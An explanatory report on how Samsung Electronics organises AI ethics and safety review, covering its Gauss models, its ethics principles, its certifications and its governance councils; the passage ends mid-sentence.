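# AI ethics and safety review at Samsung Electronics

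## How is Samsung Electronics organised, and which AI models does it use?

Samsung Electronics is a South Korean manufacturer of phones, televisions, home appliances and semiconductors. It also develops its own generative AI models, called Gauss, which produce text, code or images, and it builds AI features into its products. The company has published AI ethics principles, set up an AI Governance Council where several departments discuss AI ethics, and formed an AI Red Team, which attacks Samsung's own models to find weaknesses. In May 2024 it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises on severe AI risks, at the AI Seoul Summit. In February 2025 it issued a five-page AI Safety Framework on the safety of on-device AI, which runs on the user's phone or appliance instead of a remote server.

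At Samsung, the people who build a model and the people who put it into a product often work in different units, so understanding who can approve or stop a model requires knowing how the company is organised.

### Two divisions, two chief executives

Samsung Electronics runs its two divisions independently, according to its yearly sustainability report, *A Journey Towards a Sustainable Future* (2026). The Device eXperience (DX) Division sells finished products, and the Device Solutions (DS) Division makes semiconductors. Each division contains several units called Businesses, which have their own heads.

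| | DX Division | DS Division |
|---|---|---|
| Head, and co-CEO of the company | Tae-moon (TM) Roh | Young-hyun Jun |
| Businesses | Mobile eXperience (MX), Visual Display, Digital Appliances, Networks, Health & Medical Equipment | Memory, System LSI, Foundry |
| Main products | Phones, televisions, appliances, computers, network systems | Memory chips, phone processors, image sensors, chips made to other companies' designs |
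| Sales in 2025 | 188.0 trillion won | 130.1 trillion won |
| Operating profit in 2025 | 12.9 trillion won | 24.9 trillion won |

The chip division earns most of the profit, much of it from selling memory for other companies' AI data centres. Samsung's consumer AI features come from the DX Division.

No single chief executive leads both divisions. According to Samsung's *2025 Business Report*, the board appoints each CEO to lead one division. Jun took his post in March 2025 and Roh in November 2025. Each also runs a Business. On 21 November 2025, Samsung announced that Roh would remain head of MX, the phone business, and Jun head of Memory (Samsung, 2025). Roh is therefore one of the company's two CEOs and heads both the Business that sells Galaxy phones and the division that contains it.

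The number of CEOs has changed more than once in the relevant period. According to the business report's list of appointments, Jong-hee Han was the only CEO from May 2024 until March 2025, and Samsung issued the AI Safety Framework during that time. Jun was then the only CEO until Roh joined him. Who "the CEO" refers to in a Samsung document therefore depends on its date, and when there were two CEOs, it may be unclear which one is meant.

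Besides its divisions, Samsung Electronics has two large subsidiaries: Samsung Display, which makes screens, and Harman, which makes car electronics and audio equipment. Samsung Electronics includes both in its consolidated accounts but reports their results separately from those of DX and DS.

The wider Samsung group had 67 affiliates in Korea when it began a general rollout of AI at work in June 2026, according to *이재용 "조직 송두리째 바꿔라"… 삼성 AI 전면 도입* (조, 2026). One of them is Samsung SDS, an IT services company. It is separate from Samsung Electronics and has its own AI principles, so a policy or committee at Samsung SDS is not evidence of one at Samsung Electronics, although press coverage often calls both companies "Samsung".

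### Samsung Research and the other laboratories

Samsung Electronics sorts its research in Korea into three levels by how soon it expects a technology to reach the market. Teams inside the Businesses work on products one or two years away. Research institutes under each division look three to five years ahead. The Samsung Advanced Institute of Technology (SAIT) works on longer-term technology for the whole company.

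Samsung Research, which develops Gauss, is a middle-level institute in the DX Division. Its head is usually also the division's chief technology officer. Paul Kyungwhoon Cheun held both posts when Samsung launched the second generation of Gauss in 2024, and Samsung appointed Janghyun Yoon to both in November 2025. The people who develop Gauss and those who sell Galaxy phones therefore work in different units of the same division, under the same division head. Samsung Research's Global AI Center presented the first Gauss models.

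The chip division has its own AI Center, which Samsung (2025) mentioned when announcing that year's Samsung AI Forum. At least two groups within Samsung therefore work on AI, and Samsung Research belongs directly to only one of the two divisions.

### Gauss from 2023 to 2026

Samsung unveiled its generative AI model Gauss in Seoul on 8 November 2023, the second day of its AI Forum. Some divisions had banned staff from using OpenAI's ChatGPT earlier that year over security concerns, according to Korea Daily's *Samsung unveils generative AI model ‘Gauss’*, so replacing ChatGPT for those staff was an obvious first use for an in-house model.

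Gauss began as three models. Gauss Language drafted emails, summarised documents and translated text. Gauss Code powered code.i, an assistant for Samsung's own programmers whose functions included explaining existing code and writing test cases. Gauss Image generated and edited pictures and sharpened low-resolution ones. Samsung (2023) said Gauss was then a tool for employee productivity and promised to use it in products "in the near future".

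The second generation followed a year later. Samsung announced Gauss2 on 21 November 2024 as a multimodal model, one that handles several kinds of data together, in this case language, code and images. It came in three versions:

- Compact is a small model for use on devices.
- Balanced is a medium-sized model that runs in the cloud, on remote servers, for tasks such as writing text and code.
- Supreme is a large cloud model for demanding work. It builds on Balanced with a technique called mixture of experts, in which the network contains many specialised parts and activates only those that suit the task, which saves computation.

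Samsung gave no parameter counts for any of these models. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is the usual measure of its size. Samsung said that the models supported between 9 and 14 human languages, and that Balanced and Supreme matched or beat leading open-source models while working 1.5 to 3 times faster. It did not name those rival models or give any scores in the announcement, so outsiders cannot check the comparison.

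Cheun told the launch conference that Gauss2 was already raising productivity inside the company and that Samsung planned to integrate it into products. A year after the first unveiling, then, the language models were still mainly a workplace tool.

By November 2025 there were at least three newer versions of Gauss: Gauss 2.3, Gauss 2.3 Think and Gauss O Flash. Shaik (2025), in *Samsung develops its own Agentic AI tools and improves Gauss AI models*, took these names from a report by the Korean publication TheElec. Samsung's own announcements date the first Gauss to 2023 and Gauss2 to 2024, each a year earlier than Shaik's article does.

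The latest evidence comes from the first beta of One UI 9.5, Samsung's version of Android. In November 2026, the names of several unannounced models turned up in it, according to Gizchina's *One UI 9.5 Reveals Samsung's New Gauss AI Model Tests* (2026). The models include Gauss 4 E2B, Gauss 3.8 3B, GaussA 26B-A4B and some older GaussA 30B builds.

The labels suggest the models' sizes. "3B" normally means three billion parameters. Other developers use a label like "26B-A4B" for a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters, about four billion of them active at a time, and Google uses "E2B" for small models with an effective size of two billion parameters. If Samsung follows the same conventions, Gauss 4 E2B and Gauss 3.8 3B are small enough for a phone, and the GaussA models probably belong on a server.

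Two details suggest that Gauss 4 will run on the phone. Samsung's new Memory app contains code that checks whether a Gauss model file is on the device, and a hidden test menu lists Gauss 4 E2B beside two Google models, Gemini Nano and Gemma. The name also appears in Personal Agent Core, a component that may use information from other apps, such as a flight or a meeting in another city, to offer a weather forecast before the user leaves. A model used there could process a lot of personal information. But these names come from test code, and Samsung has not explained what each model does and may never ship some of them.

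### What Samsung's employees use

The best-documented uses of Gauss are internal. By November 2024 about 60% of the DX Division's software developers used code.i, and its monthly use had quadrupled since December 2023. The division's office staff could use the Gauss Portal, a chat service for summaries, translations and emails. Samsung extended the portal to overseas subsidiaries in April 2024. In August 2024 call-centre staff began using Gauss to sort and summarise customers' calls.

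Two more tools, Agent Builder and Sirius, came with the 2025 models. Employees can use Agent Builder to assemble an AI agent (a program that carries out a task in several steps) from ready-made blocks without writing code. Sirius searches product-development knowledge across text, tables, images and attachments. It was in beta when Shaik described it.

Until June 2026, Samsung restricted the use of outside AI services at work and steered staff towards Gauss. Nam (2026) reported in *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* that DX employees could use ChatGPT, Google's Gemini Enterprise and Anthropic's Claude from 12 June. The change followed a call by Executive Chairman Lee Jae-yong for the whole group to adopt outside AI faster. Lee is not one of the two CEOs and does not appear in the company's 2026 list of board members.

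On 11 June, the DS Division had no fixed schedule for outside services. Eleven days later, 박 (2026) reported in *오픈AI, 삼성전자 업무에 챗GPT 등 AI 지원 본격화* that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT Enterprise and its coding agent Codex to all Samsung Electronics staff in Korea, including those in the chip division, and to DX staff worldwide. The head of OpenAI's Korean office later called it one of the largest ChatGPT deployments anywhere, according to TechSpot's *Samsung is working with OpenAI on next-generation chips* (2026).

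The chip division also plans to use models from a developer other than OpenAI. Shaik (2026) reported in September, in *Samsung invests in Europe's most prominent AI startup, Mistral, to improve chips*, that Samsung led a €3 billion funding round in the French developer Mistral and plans to use its models in chip operations to improve yields, the share of usable chips in each batch.

Gauss is now one of several AI models that Samsung employees use at work. A company official told Nam that Samsung still uses it because it connects to the company's internal systems.

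### What Samsung's customers get

Samsung sells its phones' AI features under the name Galaxy AI, which covers a mixture of models. For each feature, it matters both where the model runs and who made it.

In December 2024, Samsung set out its approach to running AI models on devices and in the cloud. A model on the device responds almost immediately and keeps the user's data there, which suits personal information, but it has to be small. A model in the cloud can be much larger and can fetch current information. Samsung calls the combination hybrid AI, and Galaxy AI uses both, sometimes for the same task. In a home with several connected appliances, another option is edge AI, in which a more powerful device nearby does the computing for a weaker one.

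In a summary of its training data dated 1 January 2026, Samsung (2026) gave a partial list of what its own models do on the device: language processing and translation, image editing and enhancement, and text summarisation and analysis. The company had already described how it trained its own image models, shrank them to run on a phone, and adapted them for particular features such as Photo Ambient, a wallpaper that changes with the time and the weather.

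Neither account uses the name Gauss for the models inside the phone. Those models may belong to the Gauss family, and the plan to put Gauss2 into products makes that plausible for the language features, but Samsung's wording does not confirm it. This matters for safety review because a rule for "Gauss" and a rule for "on-device AI" could cover different models.

Galaxy AI has used Google's models since it launched with the Galaxy S24 in January 2024. At launch, Samsung used Gemini Pro, through Google's cloud, for summaries in its Notes, Voice Recorder and Keyboard apps, and Imagen 2 for generative photo editing. Samsung also lists summaries and photo edits among the on-device functions of its own models. The type of feature therefore doesn't reliably show which model is behind it, and the model can change from one phone generation to the next.

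An outside model can run on the phone instead of in the cloud. Google's Gemini Nano is small enough to do so, and the One UI 9.5 test menu shows it as an alternative to Gauss 4. Samsung can test such a model and decline to ship it, but Google chose the training data and trained the model, and Samsung's data summary explicitly excludes third-party systems.

Televisions and appliances have fewer generative features. Owners of some 2024 televisions can generate wallpapers, and some Family Hub refrigerators offer generated cover screens.

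Samsung deploys AI mostly on phones and tablets. It said about 400 million mobile devices had Galaxy AI by the end of 2025, and it aimed for 800 million in 2026. These figures count all devices that offer Galaxy AI, regardless of who made the models, so they don't show how many people use a model that Samsung built.

### Basic terms of safety testing

Red teams and safety benchmarks are two standard ways to test a model. A red team looks for failures by acting as an attacker, for example by rewording a forbidden request to get past the model's safeguards. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, scored by, for example, the share of harmful requests the model refuses. Because the questions stay the same, developers can use them to compare versions of a model. A red team can look for problems that a benchmark misses because its makers didn't think of them.

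A model card is a short document that describes one model's intended uses, test results and known limits. A data card is the equivalent for a dataset and covers its origin, contents and any restrictions on its use.

Samsung's training data summary of January 2026 resembles a data card but is much less detailed. Its date and twelve headings match those of AB 2013, a California law on the disclosure of training data. Samsung says in the summary that its generative AI was trained on about one trillion data points, a mix of public, licensed and synthetic data that may include personal information, and that collection began in 2023 and continues. The summary doesn't break this data down by model or dataset, so readers cannot tell which data was used to train Gauss2 and which was used for the image models on a phone.

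## What do Samsung's AI ethics principles require of its employees?

Samsung expects all its employees to uphold three principles when they develop or use AI: fairness, transparency and accountability. Read literally, that covers both an engineer who trains a Gauss model and an office worker who drafts an email with ChatGPT. But most of the details under the principles are promises by the company as a whole. Samsung expressly calls only ethics training mandatory for individual employees.

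### The three principles

Samsung last updated the English text on 26 June 2026. It contains ten undertakings:

| Principle | Subject | What Samsung undertakes to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Human rights | Uphold human rights throughout the life of an AI system, including dignity, autonomy and freedom of expression |
| | Diversity | Work to avoid discrimination by gender, ethnicity, nationality, income, sexual orientation, belief or other factors |
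| | Bias | Strive not to promote unfair bias, minimise it from the data collection stage, and support research into tools that detect it |
| | Accessibility | Support features and research that let everyone use AI, regardless of physical ability or other factors |
| Transparency | Disclosure | Tell users that a product or service uses AI, which should not present itself as human |
| | Explanation | Try to explain an AI's purpose, functions and limitations in language users understand |
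| | Personal data | Collect and use the minimum amount of data, and respect users' choices |
| Accountability | Social responsibility | Provide guidelines and training so that employees can assess ethical issues themselves |
| | Safety and security | Strive to prevent risks in proportion to their level, and run a security process against hacking |
| | Contribution to society | Keep reviewing whether AI projects can benefit society |

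Some of the principles are firm, such as Samsung's unqualified promise to tell users when a product uses AI. Its promise about explanation is much weaker. Samsung supports explainable AI only "to the extent technically feasible" and says it will "try to" provide an explanation. Developers cannot fully explain how a large language model arrives at a particular answer, so the first qualification allows Samsung to leave a great deal unexplained.

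Samsung also says it will "strive" for safety. The principles don't define the levels of risk, and none of the ten undertakings sets a test that a model must pass before release. An employee deciding whether to hold back a risky feature would not find the answer in the principles.

The Korean and English versions of the 2024 policy differ in places. In the Korean version, Samsung strives to prevent discrimination "without reasonable grounds", but the English version, *AI Ethics Principles*, omits that qualifier. The Korean version is stricter on disclosure and states that an AI system must not let users mistake it for a human. The English version has a muddled promise to "inform that AI should not represent itself as a human". Samsung doesn't say which version prevails, so staff in Seoul and London could reasonably understand the rules slightly differently.

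Samsung established the three principles in 2019, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Home Appliance Division Obtains Korea's First 'AI Management System Certification'* (June 2023), but their current wording may be more recent. Samsung's undated American page, *AI Ethics*, has a different text. It is probably older than the 2024 policy, because it describes staff training as a future plan.

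The American wording is firmer in several places. It promises that Samsung "will not encourage or propagate negative or unfair bias", while in the current text the company is "committed not to" do so and strives to avoid it. The change to the promise about explanation matters more. On the American page, users should be able to understand an AI's "decision or recommendation", again as far as technology allows. The current text offers an explanation of the AI's purpose, functions and limits. A company can meet the current promise with a good help page, without explaining why the AI gave a particular user a particular answer.

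### How the principles reach daily work

Employees receive an AI Ethics Implementation Guide. According to Samsung's *Implementing our AI Ethics Principles*, the guide's guidelines and checklists show them how to apply the principles when they design, develop, distribute and operate AI products and services. The guide is internal, so outsiders don't know its contents. Employees also receive standard forms for model cards and data cards.

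The most specific published procedure concerns biased data. Employees use a self-diagnosis checklist to see whether data that an AI uses or generates contains bias, for example about race, gender or age. They discard any data that does. A feedback process is then meant to prevent the same biased data from being used or generated again.

As written, this rule is stricter than the principle behind it, which only commits Samsung to minimising bias. But Samsung doesn't define biased content or say who completes the checklist and whether anyone else reviews the answers. Taken literally, the rule would also cause problems for developers training a filter to recognise racist language, because they need examples of it, so there are presumably exceptions that Samsung hasn't described.

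Discarding data also does not correct bias that comes from missing data. Asia Business Daily reported that Samsung was gradually adding data, such as more dog breeds, for its Bespoke Jet Bot AI robot vacuum cleaner as it released the product in new regions. A vacuum cleaner trained on too few breeds may fail to recognise some customers' dogs, and the remedy is to collect more pictures. It is unclear whether the checklist prompts employees to look for such gaps.

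Once a service is live, Samsung relies on monitoring and alerts. Its 2024 policy described a "monitoring/alert function" meant to prevent serious fairness violations. By June 2026, Samsung was describing systems that "proactively intervene" when they detect a risk of bias. The change may reflect a more capable system or just a better translation. Samsung doesn't explain what triggers an alert, who receives it or how the systems intervene. It also doesn't say whether the alerts cover on-device AI, which would be harder to monitor centrally because the user's data can stay on the phone.

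Samsung has required all employees to take ethics training since 2024. The training covers international trends in AI ethics and regulation, as well as AI ethics guidelines for employees, and the company's AI experts have special courses. Samsung had 259,149 employees at the end of 2025, so the training probably reaches more people than any other part of the system. Samsung doesn't state how long the course takes, whether staff must repeat it or how many have completed it. It does say that every employee must complete privacy training each year, with further training for those who handle personal data.

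Samsung also does not name a penalty for employees who ignore the AI principles. Pay and promotion could be another incentive to follow them. Since 2021, Samsung has included sustainability indicators in its executives' performance evaluations, and its examples of these indicators include regulatory compliance and product accessibility. Accessibility is one of the commitments under the fairness principle, so executives have at least one personal reason to care about part of the AI principles. The examples do not include biased data, explanation or AI safety.

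### Bixby's sensitive-word process

In its 2026 sustainability report, Samsung uses one product to show how it applies AI ethics: Bixby, its voice assistant. The aim is to keep Bixby from fostering or reinforcing unfair bias, and the method centres on sensitive words. There are five steps:

1. **Policy.** Samsung sets rules for handling sensitive words, taking account of each country's laws, social ethics and consumer sentiment.
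2. **Database.** It compiles the words themselves, under headings such as religion, nationality, race, gender, crime and emergencies.
3. **Development.** Engineers build a recognition engine, the software that spots these words, and Samsung updates the database periodically.
4. **Verification.** Testers search for sensitive words to check that the engine recognises them.
5. **Operation.** With the service live, Samsung watches for problems involving sensitive words and responds to them.

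Suppose a new insult for an ethnic group spreads online in one country. Samsung would add the word to the database, check that the engine recognises it, and have Bixby treat it according to the policy for that country. Samsung has not made public how Bixby would then respond. It might refuse to answer, give a prepared neutral reply or do something else, depending on the category. Emergencies presumably need a different response from insults, since a user who mentions an emergency may need help.

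This is a concrete procedure, with a testing step and a way to correct mistakes after launch. But it has the usual weakness of word lists, because bias often involves no sensitive word. An assistant that assumed every nurse was a woman and every engineer a man could pass a sensitive-word test. A harmless sentence may also contain a listed word. Samsung reports no error rates for the engine, so it is hard to tell how often it misses bias or flags harmless sentences.

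The process also suits an older kind of assistant better than a generative one. A generative model composes new sentences, and many of its possible failures, such as giving dangerous instructions politely, have little to do with vocabulary. Samsung tests for those risks separately, including through its AI Red Team. The Bixby example therefore shows how Samsung handles one kind of fairness problem but gives little indication of how the company would review a Gauss model.

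### The home appliance certificate

On 15 June 2023, Samsung's home appliance business became the first organisation in Korea to be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. The Korean Standards Association carried out the assessment and, according to Asia Business Daily, looked at whether the business properly managed security, fairness, transparency and the quality of data and systems, from planning an appliance to its disposal.

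A management-system certificate covers how an organisation runs itself. The final draft of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), requires an AI policy, assigned responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and corrective action. The organisation sets the scope of its own system, and the standard deliberately avoids specific guidance on management processes. Certification is therefore evidence that the appliance business had working procedures when KSA assessed it, but it doesn't show that any particular model reached a given level of safety.

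The Digital Appliances Business holds the certificate. Samsung has published nothing that extends it to phones, televisions, semiconductors, or Samsung Research and its Gauss models. Some appliances may use models from Samsung Research, but Samsung doesn't say whether the assessors traced any model back to the laboratory that built it.

LG (2024), Samsung's main domestic rival, announced in February 2024 that KSA had certified it to the same standard. A footnote limited the certificate to products made at two plants in Changwon, South Korea. Samsung's descriptions of its own certificate include no equivalent statement of scope.

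The date is also a problem, because ISO/IEC (2023) published the standard on 18 December 2023, six months after Samsung received its certificate. The final draft also came too late, since the vote on it ran from 6 October to 1 December. The version that existed in June was the earlier Draft International Standard, which was open for public comment until 2 January 2023, according to AI Standards Hub's *Information Technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system*.

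KSA must therefore have assessed Samsung against a draft, most likely that one, or against its own criteria based on a draft. Neither Samsung nor Asia Business Daily says which text KSA used. Samsung still describes the award simply as ISO/IEC 42001 certification, which is misleading unless the standard's publication date is also given.

The companion standard for assessors, ISO/IEC 42006, was also still a draft in October 2024, according to ISO/IEC. It sets requirements for organisations that certify AI management systems and is meant to make their certificates comparable. KSA may have been thorough in 2023, but there was not yet an agreed international way to audit these systems.

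Management system certificates usually last three years, so this one would have needed renewal around June 2026. A renewal would presumably have used the published standard and removed the doubt about the text. Samsung mentioned only the 2023 award in its update of 26 June 2026.

Later outside checks have also focused on appliances. In March 2026, the Norwegian certification company Nemko gave its AI Trust Mark to Samsung's remote diagnosis service, which uses AI to detect faults such as refrigerant leaks. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics' 'Remote Diagnosis for Home Appliances' Service Becomes First in Korea* also reports that Samsung's appliance products and services have received 17 AI+ certificates from KSA. These certifications complement the 2023 certificate because they apply to individual products and services, and the AI+ assessment of the diagnosis service included its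 AI model's performance. Samsung SDS also received an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in August 2024 (Samsung SDS, 2024), but it doesn't cover Samsung Electronics.

### Which duties can outsiders check?

Outsiders can check whether Samsung meets the duties that show up in a finished product. Anyone with a Galaxy phone can see whether Samsung labels a feature as AI and explains its limitations. Disabled users can judge whether they can operate the feature. Researchers can look for bias by entering pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention.

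Journalists did a small test of this kind in February 2025. A Reddit user had noticed that Galaxy AI would check the spelling and grammar of "my skin is white" but not of "my skin is black", which it flagged as possibly inappropriate. Android Authority reported in *Samsung's inconsistent Galaxy AI content filter is causing some odd problems* (2025) that a member of its staff got the same results, and that the filter also accepted "brown". When the sentences described another person's skin, the filter flagged both "black" and "white" but accepted "brown".

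A handful of sentences is too few to show how common such errors are. It is also unclear whether Samsung or Google built the filter, and nothing connects it to Bixby's word database. Still, a product on sale treated skin colours unequally a year after Samsung made ethics training mandatory, and finding this took no inside knowledge. Samsung's checklist and alerts are supposed to catch this sort of fault, so they either missed it or didn't cover this feature.

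The internal duties are much harder to check. Outsiders can't see a completed checklist, a discarded dataset or an alert, and Samsung publishes no totals for any of them. The promise to collect the minimum amount of personal data falls somewhere in between. For its robot vacuum cleaner, Samsung said it kept information about recognised objects for no more than 24 hours. That limit is specific enough for a regulator to verify, though a customer would have to trust Samsung.

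Samsung supplements self-assessment with audits in its supply chain. It reports that 2,190 suppliers assessed themselves in 2025, its own auditors inspected 387 suppliers on site, and outside firms audited 161. For AI ethics, by contrast, it describes self-assessment and internal oversight by the AI Governance Council, with outside certification only for appliances. Samsung also reports 8,897 privacy consultations in 2025, so it is evidently willing to release figures about internal reviews. Similar figures for AI, such as the number of datasets rejected or features changed after an ethics check, would give outsiders some idea of how often the principles change what employees do.

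## Who oversees AI ethics at Samsung, and to whom do they report?

The AI Governance Council oversees AI ethics at Samsung Electronics, and Samsung gives two accounts of where the council sends important issues. On its website, Samsung says they go to the AI Strategy Committee, a management body that the CEO chairs. In its 2026 sustainability report, Samsung says key issues go to the Sustainability Committee, which consists of independent members of the board. The difference matters because a CEO is responsible for selling the products under discussion, while independent directors have no management role.

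### Members and tasks of the council

Samsung names three departments, the AI Strategy Team, Samsung Research and the Compliance Team, as members of the council, but it introduces the list with "such as", so there may be others. None of the three is known to belong to the chip division, and the list includes none of the Businesses that sell the finished products. Samsung doesn't name the council's chair or any individual member, or say how often the council meets.

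On its website, Samsung lists the council's tasks as "support, education, and oversight" for AI development processes and developer tools. In its sustainability report, Samsung adds that the council sets up those processes and gives developers tools and guides for ethical AI. The council therefore helps write the procedure, helps developers follow it and checks that they do.

Samsung also says it formed the council to run "its own inspection process", but it doesn't describe an inspection. Members might examine every model, examine a sample or only read the checklists that developers fill in, and "oversight" could mean any of these. The council's stated tasks don't include approving or refusing a release.

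Samsung is more open about comparable bodies. In the same report, Samsung names a responsible executive for privacy, information security and product quality, and says what the committee in each area does:

| Area | Responsible executive | Committee | Stated role | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Head of the Global Privacy Team | Privacy Steering Committee | Decides on privacy policies and safeguards | Not stated |
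| Information security | Head of the Information Security Center | Information Security Committee | Decides on key security policies | Monthly |
| Product quality | Head of the Global CS (customer satisfaction) Center | Quality Innovation Committee | Highest decision-making body on quality | Monthly |
| AI ethics | None named | AI Governance Council | Supports, educates and oversees | Not stated |

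Samsung lists the members of the Quality Innovation Committee (the CEO, the chief financial officer, the chief technology officer and the heads of the Businesses) and its usual agenda. It may have similar rules for the AI Governance Council that it does not publish. A regulator can tell which executive to ask about privacy, but not which one to ask about AI ethics.

### One council with two names

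The council used to be the AI Ethics Council. Its name, its members and the body above it differ between documents:

| Document | Name of the council | Named members | Who receives important issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI policy, 2024 | AI Ethics Council | Samsung Research, Compliance Team | Sustainability Committee |
| Website, 26 June 2026 | AI Governance Council | AI Strategy Team, Samsung Research, Compliance Team | AI Strategy Committee |
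| Sustainability report 2026, English | Both names | AI Strategy Team, Samsung Research, Compliance Team | Sustainability Committee |
| Sustainability report 2026, Korean | AI Governance Council | AI Strategy Team, Samsung Research, Compliance Team | Sustainability Committee |

Samsung's English sustainability report uses the names "AI Governance Council" and "AI Ethics Council" in the same paragraph, but both refer to one council. The Korean text calls it AI 거버넌스 협의회 (AI Governance Council) throughout. The older name, "AI Ethics Council", is probably left over from an earlier translation.

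Two more differences in names come only from translation. Samsung now uses "Sustainability Committee" for the board committee that the English version of its 2024 policy lists as the "Sustainable Management Committee"; the Korean name is the same. The AI Strategy Committee appears as the "AI Strategy Council" in the English sustainability report.

The Korean name for the AI Strategy Committee ends in 협의체, roughly "consultative body", while the name for the Quality Innovation Committee ends in the more formal 위원회, "committee". Samsung doesn't use these words consistently enough for the name to show whether the AI body only gives advice. For example, bodies led by the division heads presumably have considerable influence, though their name also suggests consultation.

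Samsung changed "ethics" to "governance" in the Korean name as well as the English one. The 2024 policy used the name AI 윤리협의회, in which 윤리 means "ethics". Samsung gives no reason for the change. "Governance" is broader and can cover regulation and internal controls as well as fairness, which would fit the arrival of the AI Strategy Team. The stated tasks have barely changed, though, as support, education and oversight were already among them in 2024.

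The 2025 sustainability report helps to date the change. It includes figures from June 2025, and Jun signed it as the only CEO. Its chart of governance bodies lists four councils for social issues, which deal with labour and human rights, privacy, security and quality. The chart doesn't list an AI council and the report has no chapter on AI ethics, but the following year's report has both.

The council existed in 2024, but Samsung left it off the 2025 chart, evidently because it didn't yet count the council among the main bodies to show investors. The omission doesn't mean that Samsung had dissolved it. Samsung began including it between mid-2025 and mid-2026. The renaming and the AI Strategy Team's arrival on the council are harder to date. Because the 2025 chart doesn't show the council under either name, each could have happened at any time between the 2024 policy and June 2026.

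### Two reporting routes

In the Korean version of the sustainability report, Samsung also sends important issues to the Sustainability Committee, so translation doesn't explain why the report and the web page differ on who hears them. It is also unclear which is newer, since the report contains figures from May 2026 and Samsung last updated the web page on 26 June.

Both accounts could be true. At the start of its chapter on AI ethics, Samsung says that the Sustainability Committee and the AI Strategy Committee lead its AI governance together. The council might take an issue to the AI Strategy Committee for discussion, and the board's committee might then receive a report.

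Samsung's wording gives this reading some support. In 2024, the board's committee received reports on important issues and discussed them, but in the 2026 report it only receives them. According to the website, the AI Strategy Committee now does both. If Samsung chose these words carefully, discussion of difficult AI issues has moved from independent directors to management, and the directors learn of the issues afterwards.

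A simpler possibility is that Samsung changed the reporting line and updated the web page, while the sustainability report kept an old sentence with the council's new name. Companies reuse a lot of text in their reports from year to year. Samsung could clear this up with one sentence describing both routes.

The governance chart in the 2026 report places the AI Governance Council in the bottom row, below the two divisions' sustainability councils, which report to the board and its Sustainability Committee "as needed". The chart omits the AI Strategy Committee. An issue might therefore pass through a division's council on its way up, although the text on AI ethics mentions no such step.

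Samsung also doesn't define an "important" or "key" issue, or say who decides which issues qualify. If the council learned that a summarising feature sometimes reveals personal data, it might treat this as a fault for the engineers to fix, and neither the CEO nor the board would need to be told. The reporting rule for privacy is firmer, because the Privacy Steering Committee regularly reports major issues to the board and senior management.

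### Which CEO chairs the AI Strategy Committee?

Samsung says that "the CEO" chairs the AI Strategy Committee, but Roh and Jun both signed the 2026 report as CEO.

The Korean text doesn't identify the chair either. It uses 대표이사 (representative director), the formal title of both men. Korean nouns don't have to be marked as singular or plural, so the phrase could mean that one of them chairs the committee or that they chair it together.

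Roh seems more likely to be the chair, because his division is responsible for most of Samsung's consumer AI. But Jun, a vice chairman, outranks Roh, a president. The AI Strategy Team also works with AI Strategy Groups in each Business, which, taken literally, includes the chip Businesses under Jun.

Samsung also says that "the CEO" chairs the Quality Innovation Committee, without specifying which one. The Korean report, unlike the English version, introduces the quality system as the DX Division's, which suggests that the chair is Roh. The Korean passage on AI has no such qualifier.

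A concern about a Galaxy phone feature would go to the head of the business that sells it if Roh is the chair, but to someone outside that business if Jun is. Samsung's choice of chair therefore affects how independent the committee is from the products it discusses, and Samsung could clarify this by naming the chair.

### The Sustainability Committee and its agendas

The board set up the Sustainability Committee in July 2021 by expanding its Governance Committee. All of Samsung's independent directors sit on it. Samsung's *Sustainability Committee* lists five members: Jun-Sung Kim (chair), Je-Yoon Shin, Eunnyeong Heo, Hye-Kyung Cho and Hyuk-Jae Lee. Shin chairs the board.

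The committee must meet at least once every half year. A majority of its members must be present, and it decides by a majority of those who attend. Its remit covers sustainability strategy and policy, shareholder value, other matters that may significantly affect either, and anything the board delegates to it. AI is not listed, but the wording is broad enough to include it. The directors may also have relevant knowledge, as Samsung counts robotics, AI and semiconductors among their fields of expertise.

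Samsung publishes the date, attendance and agenda of each meeting, so outsiders can check whether AI issues reached the committee. The agendas for 2025 were as follows:

| Date | Agenda, apart from investor relations updates |
|---|---|
| 24 January | Plans for the 2025 sustainability report; Quality Innovation Committee |
| 29 April | Appointment of the committee's head; health and safety goals; disclosure rules; climate scenarios |
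| 30 July | Stakeholder engagement; a platform for sustainability data |
| 28 October | Shareholder activism trends; environmental strategy; the DX Division's carbon target |
| 26 November | Shareholder returns |

None of the roughly 30 agenda items from the nine meetings in 2024 and 2025 mentions AI in its title. During those two years, Samsung launched Galaxy AI and Gauss2 and signed the commitments in Seoul. It issued its AI Safety Framework between the January and April meetings of 2025, but neither meeting's agenda lists it.

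The agenda titles are too short to show everything the directors discussed. They could have discussed AI under "disclosure regulation trends" or while planning the sustainability report. They may have received written reports between meetings, or the full board may have dealt with the subject. Some titles are hard to interpret at all, such as the July 2023 item "Report on progress of The Universe". The list may also contain mistakes, since the agendas for July and October 2024 are identical. This could mean that the committee returned to the same four subjects or that someone copied the wrong entry.

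Even so, the omission is harder to dismiss because past agendas often showed when an internal council reported to these directors. In July 2016, the committee's predecessor dealt with the creation of a CSR Risk Management Council, a body for risks related to corporate social responsibility. The agendas Samsung published for November 2016 through April 2018 include seven reports from that council or about its work. The Quality Innovation Committee, which Samsung established in 2024, appeared on the agenda by name in January 2025.

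The absence of AI from the agendas probably has one of three causes. The council may have found no issue important enough to report, its reports may have appeared under other headings, or it may have rarely used its formal route to the board. The agendas don't show which. The first would be surprising, given how many AI products Samsung released in the period.

Samsung's choice of priorities may partly explain this. For the 2025 report, Samsung selected eight "material" topics, those it considered most important for its sustainability work, and reported them to the Sustainability Committee. They included climate change, water, the supply chain, information security and product quality. AI ethics was not a separate topic, so the committee had less reason to make it a separate agenda item.

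None of these agendas shows whether the arrangement that Samsung described in 2026 is in use. In July 2026 the published list still ended with the meeting of 26 November 2025, although the committee's rules require a meeting in the first half of the year. Samsung had updated the list of members on the same page, which had shrunk from six to five. The 2026 agendas will be better evidence, because the AI Governance Council was on the company's governance chart by then. An item that named the council would confirm that the route to the board is in use.

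### The AI Strategy Team's double role

The AI Strategy Team helps to decide what Samsung does with AI and also helps to check that Samsung does it responsibly. Samsung gives it these jobs:

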